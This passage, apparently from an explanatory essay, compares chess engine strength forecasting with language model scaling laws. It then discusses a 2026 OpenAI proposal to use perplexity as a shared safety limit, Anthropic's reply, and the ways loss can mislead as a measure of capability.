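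In both fields, people extrapolated the curve before anyone could explain its slope. In chess, the shape of the search tree explains how much computation an extra ply takes, but not how much playing strength it adds. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they had no solid theoretical understanding of their scaling laws, and called the relations with model size and compute "especially mysterious". *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear.

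Without a theory, nobody can tell where a trend should end. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their formulas would contradict each other at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of training (one petaflop/s-day is 8.6 × 10^19 operations). They expected the laws to fail at or before that point, which they thought was many orders of magnitude away. But only two years later, Chinchilla's training used about 6,800 petaflop/s-days.

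The contradiction came from their advice to add data slowly. If data grows with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the two formulas fall at nearly the same rate and the predicted limit moves much further out. The Deep Thought projection had instead been too optimistic, because it assumed a gain of 80 points per doubling and Deep Blue gained about half that.

The difference between inference and training compute matters most for cost, because a developer pays for training once and for inference with every answer. Jones found that training and search could replace each other at a fairly steady rate in Hex, but the loss laws contain no term for inference, so no such rate can be derived from them. The chess curve alone is therefore little help in predicting how much a larger training run will help.

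Ratings and losses also have different limitations near the best possible performance. Because ratings are relative, self-play matches can't measure how far the best copy is from perfect play. Loss is absolute, and the 2022 formula includes an estimate of its floor, though only one extrapolated from models well above it. Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding random tokens to a test text, which would raise every model's loss by the same amount. The gap above that floor would then be more meaningful than the loss itself, and a small reduction in loss could mean a large improvement. In chess, draws from balanced openings can similarly hide most of the difference between two engines.

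Perfect play is a fixed limit, since nobody can make chess harder without changing the game or its starting positions. Scores on a language model test also stop at 100%, but researchers can replace the test with a harder one, and the tasks people want done have no common maximum. Chess researchers could say in advance that a match against the world champion would settle their forecasts, but forecasters who extrapolate a language model's loss have no equivalent event.

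### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers should use language models' cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. The post proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the measure on 30 November and called it their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be.

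Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, which overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists. The last column of the next table shows each figure as a typical probability (the geometric mean) for the right token.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
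| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures by date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the old rate but less than one at the new rate. A trend over time can't be used to predict a change in its causes, and Levy's chart of chess ratings by year had the same weakness. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would prefer a plot against training compute, which is what a scaling law needs.

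Ord wrote in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the growth of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had stalled. In the same figures, OpenAI's loss changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but it then fell rapidly in 2026, so Ord's argument is now out of date. Mowshowitz also mentions Ord's concern that the measurement may have produced the shape of the graph. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set is small.

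Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 paper with Sam McCandlish, wrote Anthropic's reply. The 2020 paper had left open whether lower loss would improve results on useful tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives examples from Kaplan's reply, with scores on a capability index.

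| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third on the index. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Like loss, the index is a proxy for what models can do, but the mismatch between the two is too large to ignore if a limit is meant to reflect capability.

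Pachocki states that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity, so perplexity does not capture the effect of the kind of computation that chess researchers varied. A comparable chess test would score programs on their evaluation functions alone. Belle would get the same score at 4 plies as at 9, although those versions were more than 1,000 rating points apart in Thompson's second experiment. Self-play did measure the value of search, though it exaggerated that value in some matches.

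A binding limit would also give developers incentives that chess ratings did not. According to oaoage, Kaplan warns that developers could shift the number by changing how they train or format the test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. These are predictions, since no developer has yet worked under such a limit.

Losses per token from different laboratories, like Elo ratings from different pools, are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.67, and the second is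 below the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. A common limit would have to measure loss per character or per word on the same text.

Lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers, even on identical text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) includes a mathematical analysis of when loss and accuracy disagree. In an invented example, one model gives the right token a probability of 51% every time. Its first choice is always right, and its loss is 0.67. Another model gives the right token 95% in eight cases out of ten and 30% in the other two, where it prefers a wrong token. Its first choice is right only 80% of the time, but its average loss is lower, at 0.28.

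The two companies' positions are closer than they appear in this exchange. Pachocki's proposal allows for measurements besides perplexity, and Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. They disagree mainly about how much weight a limit should give to loss.
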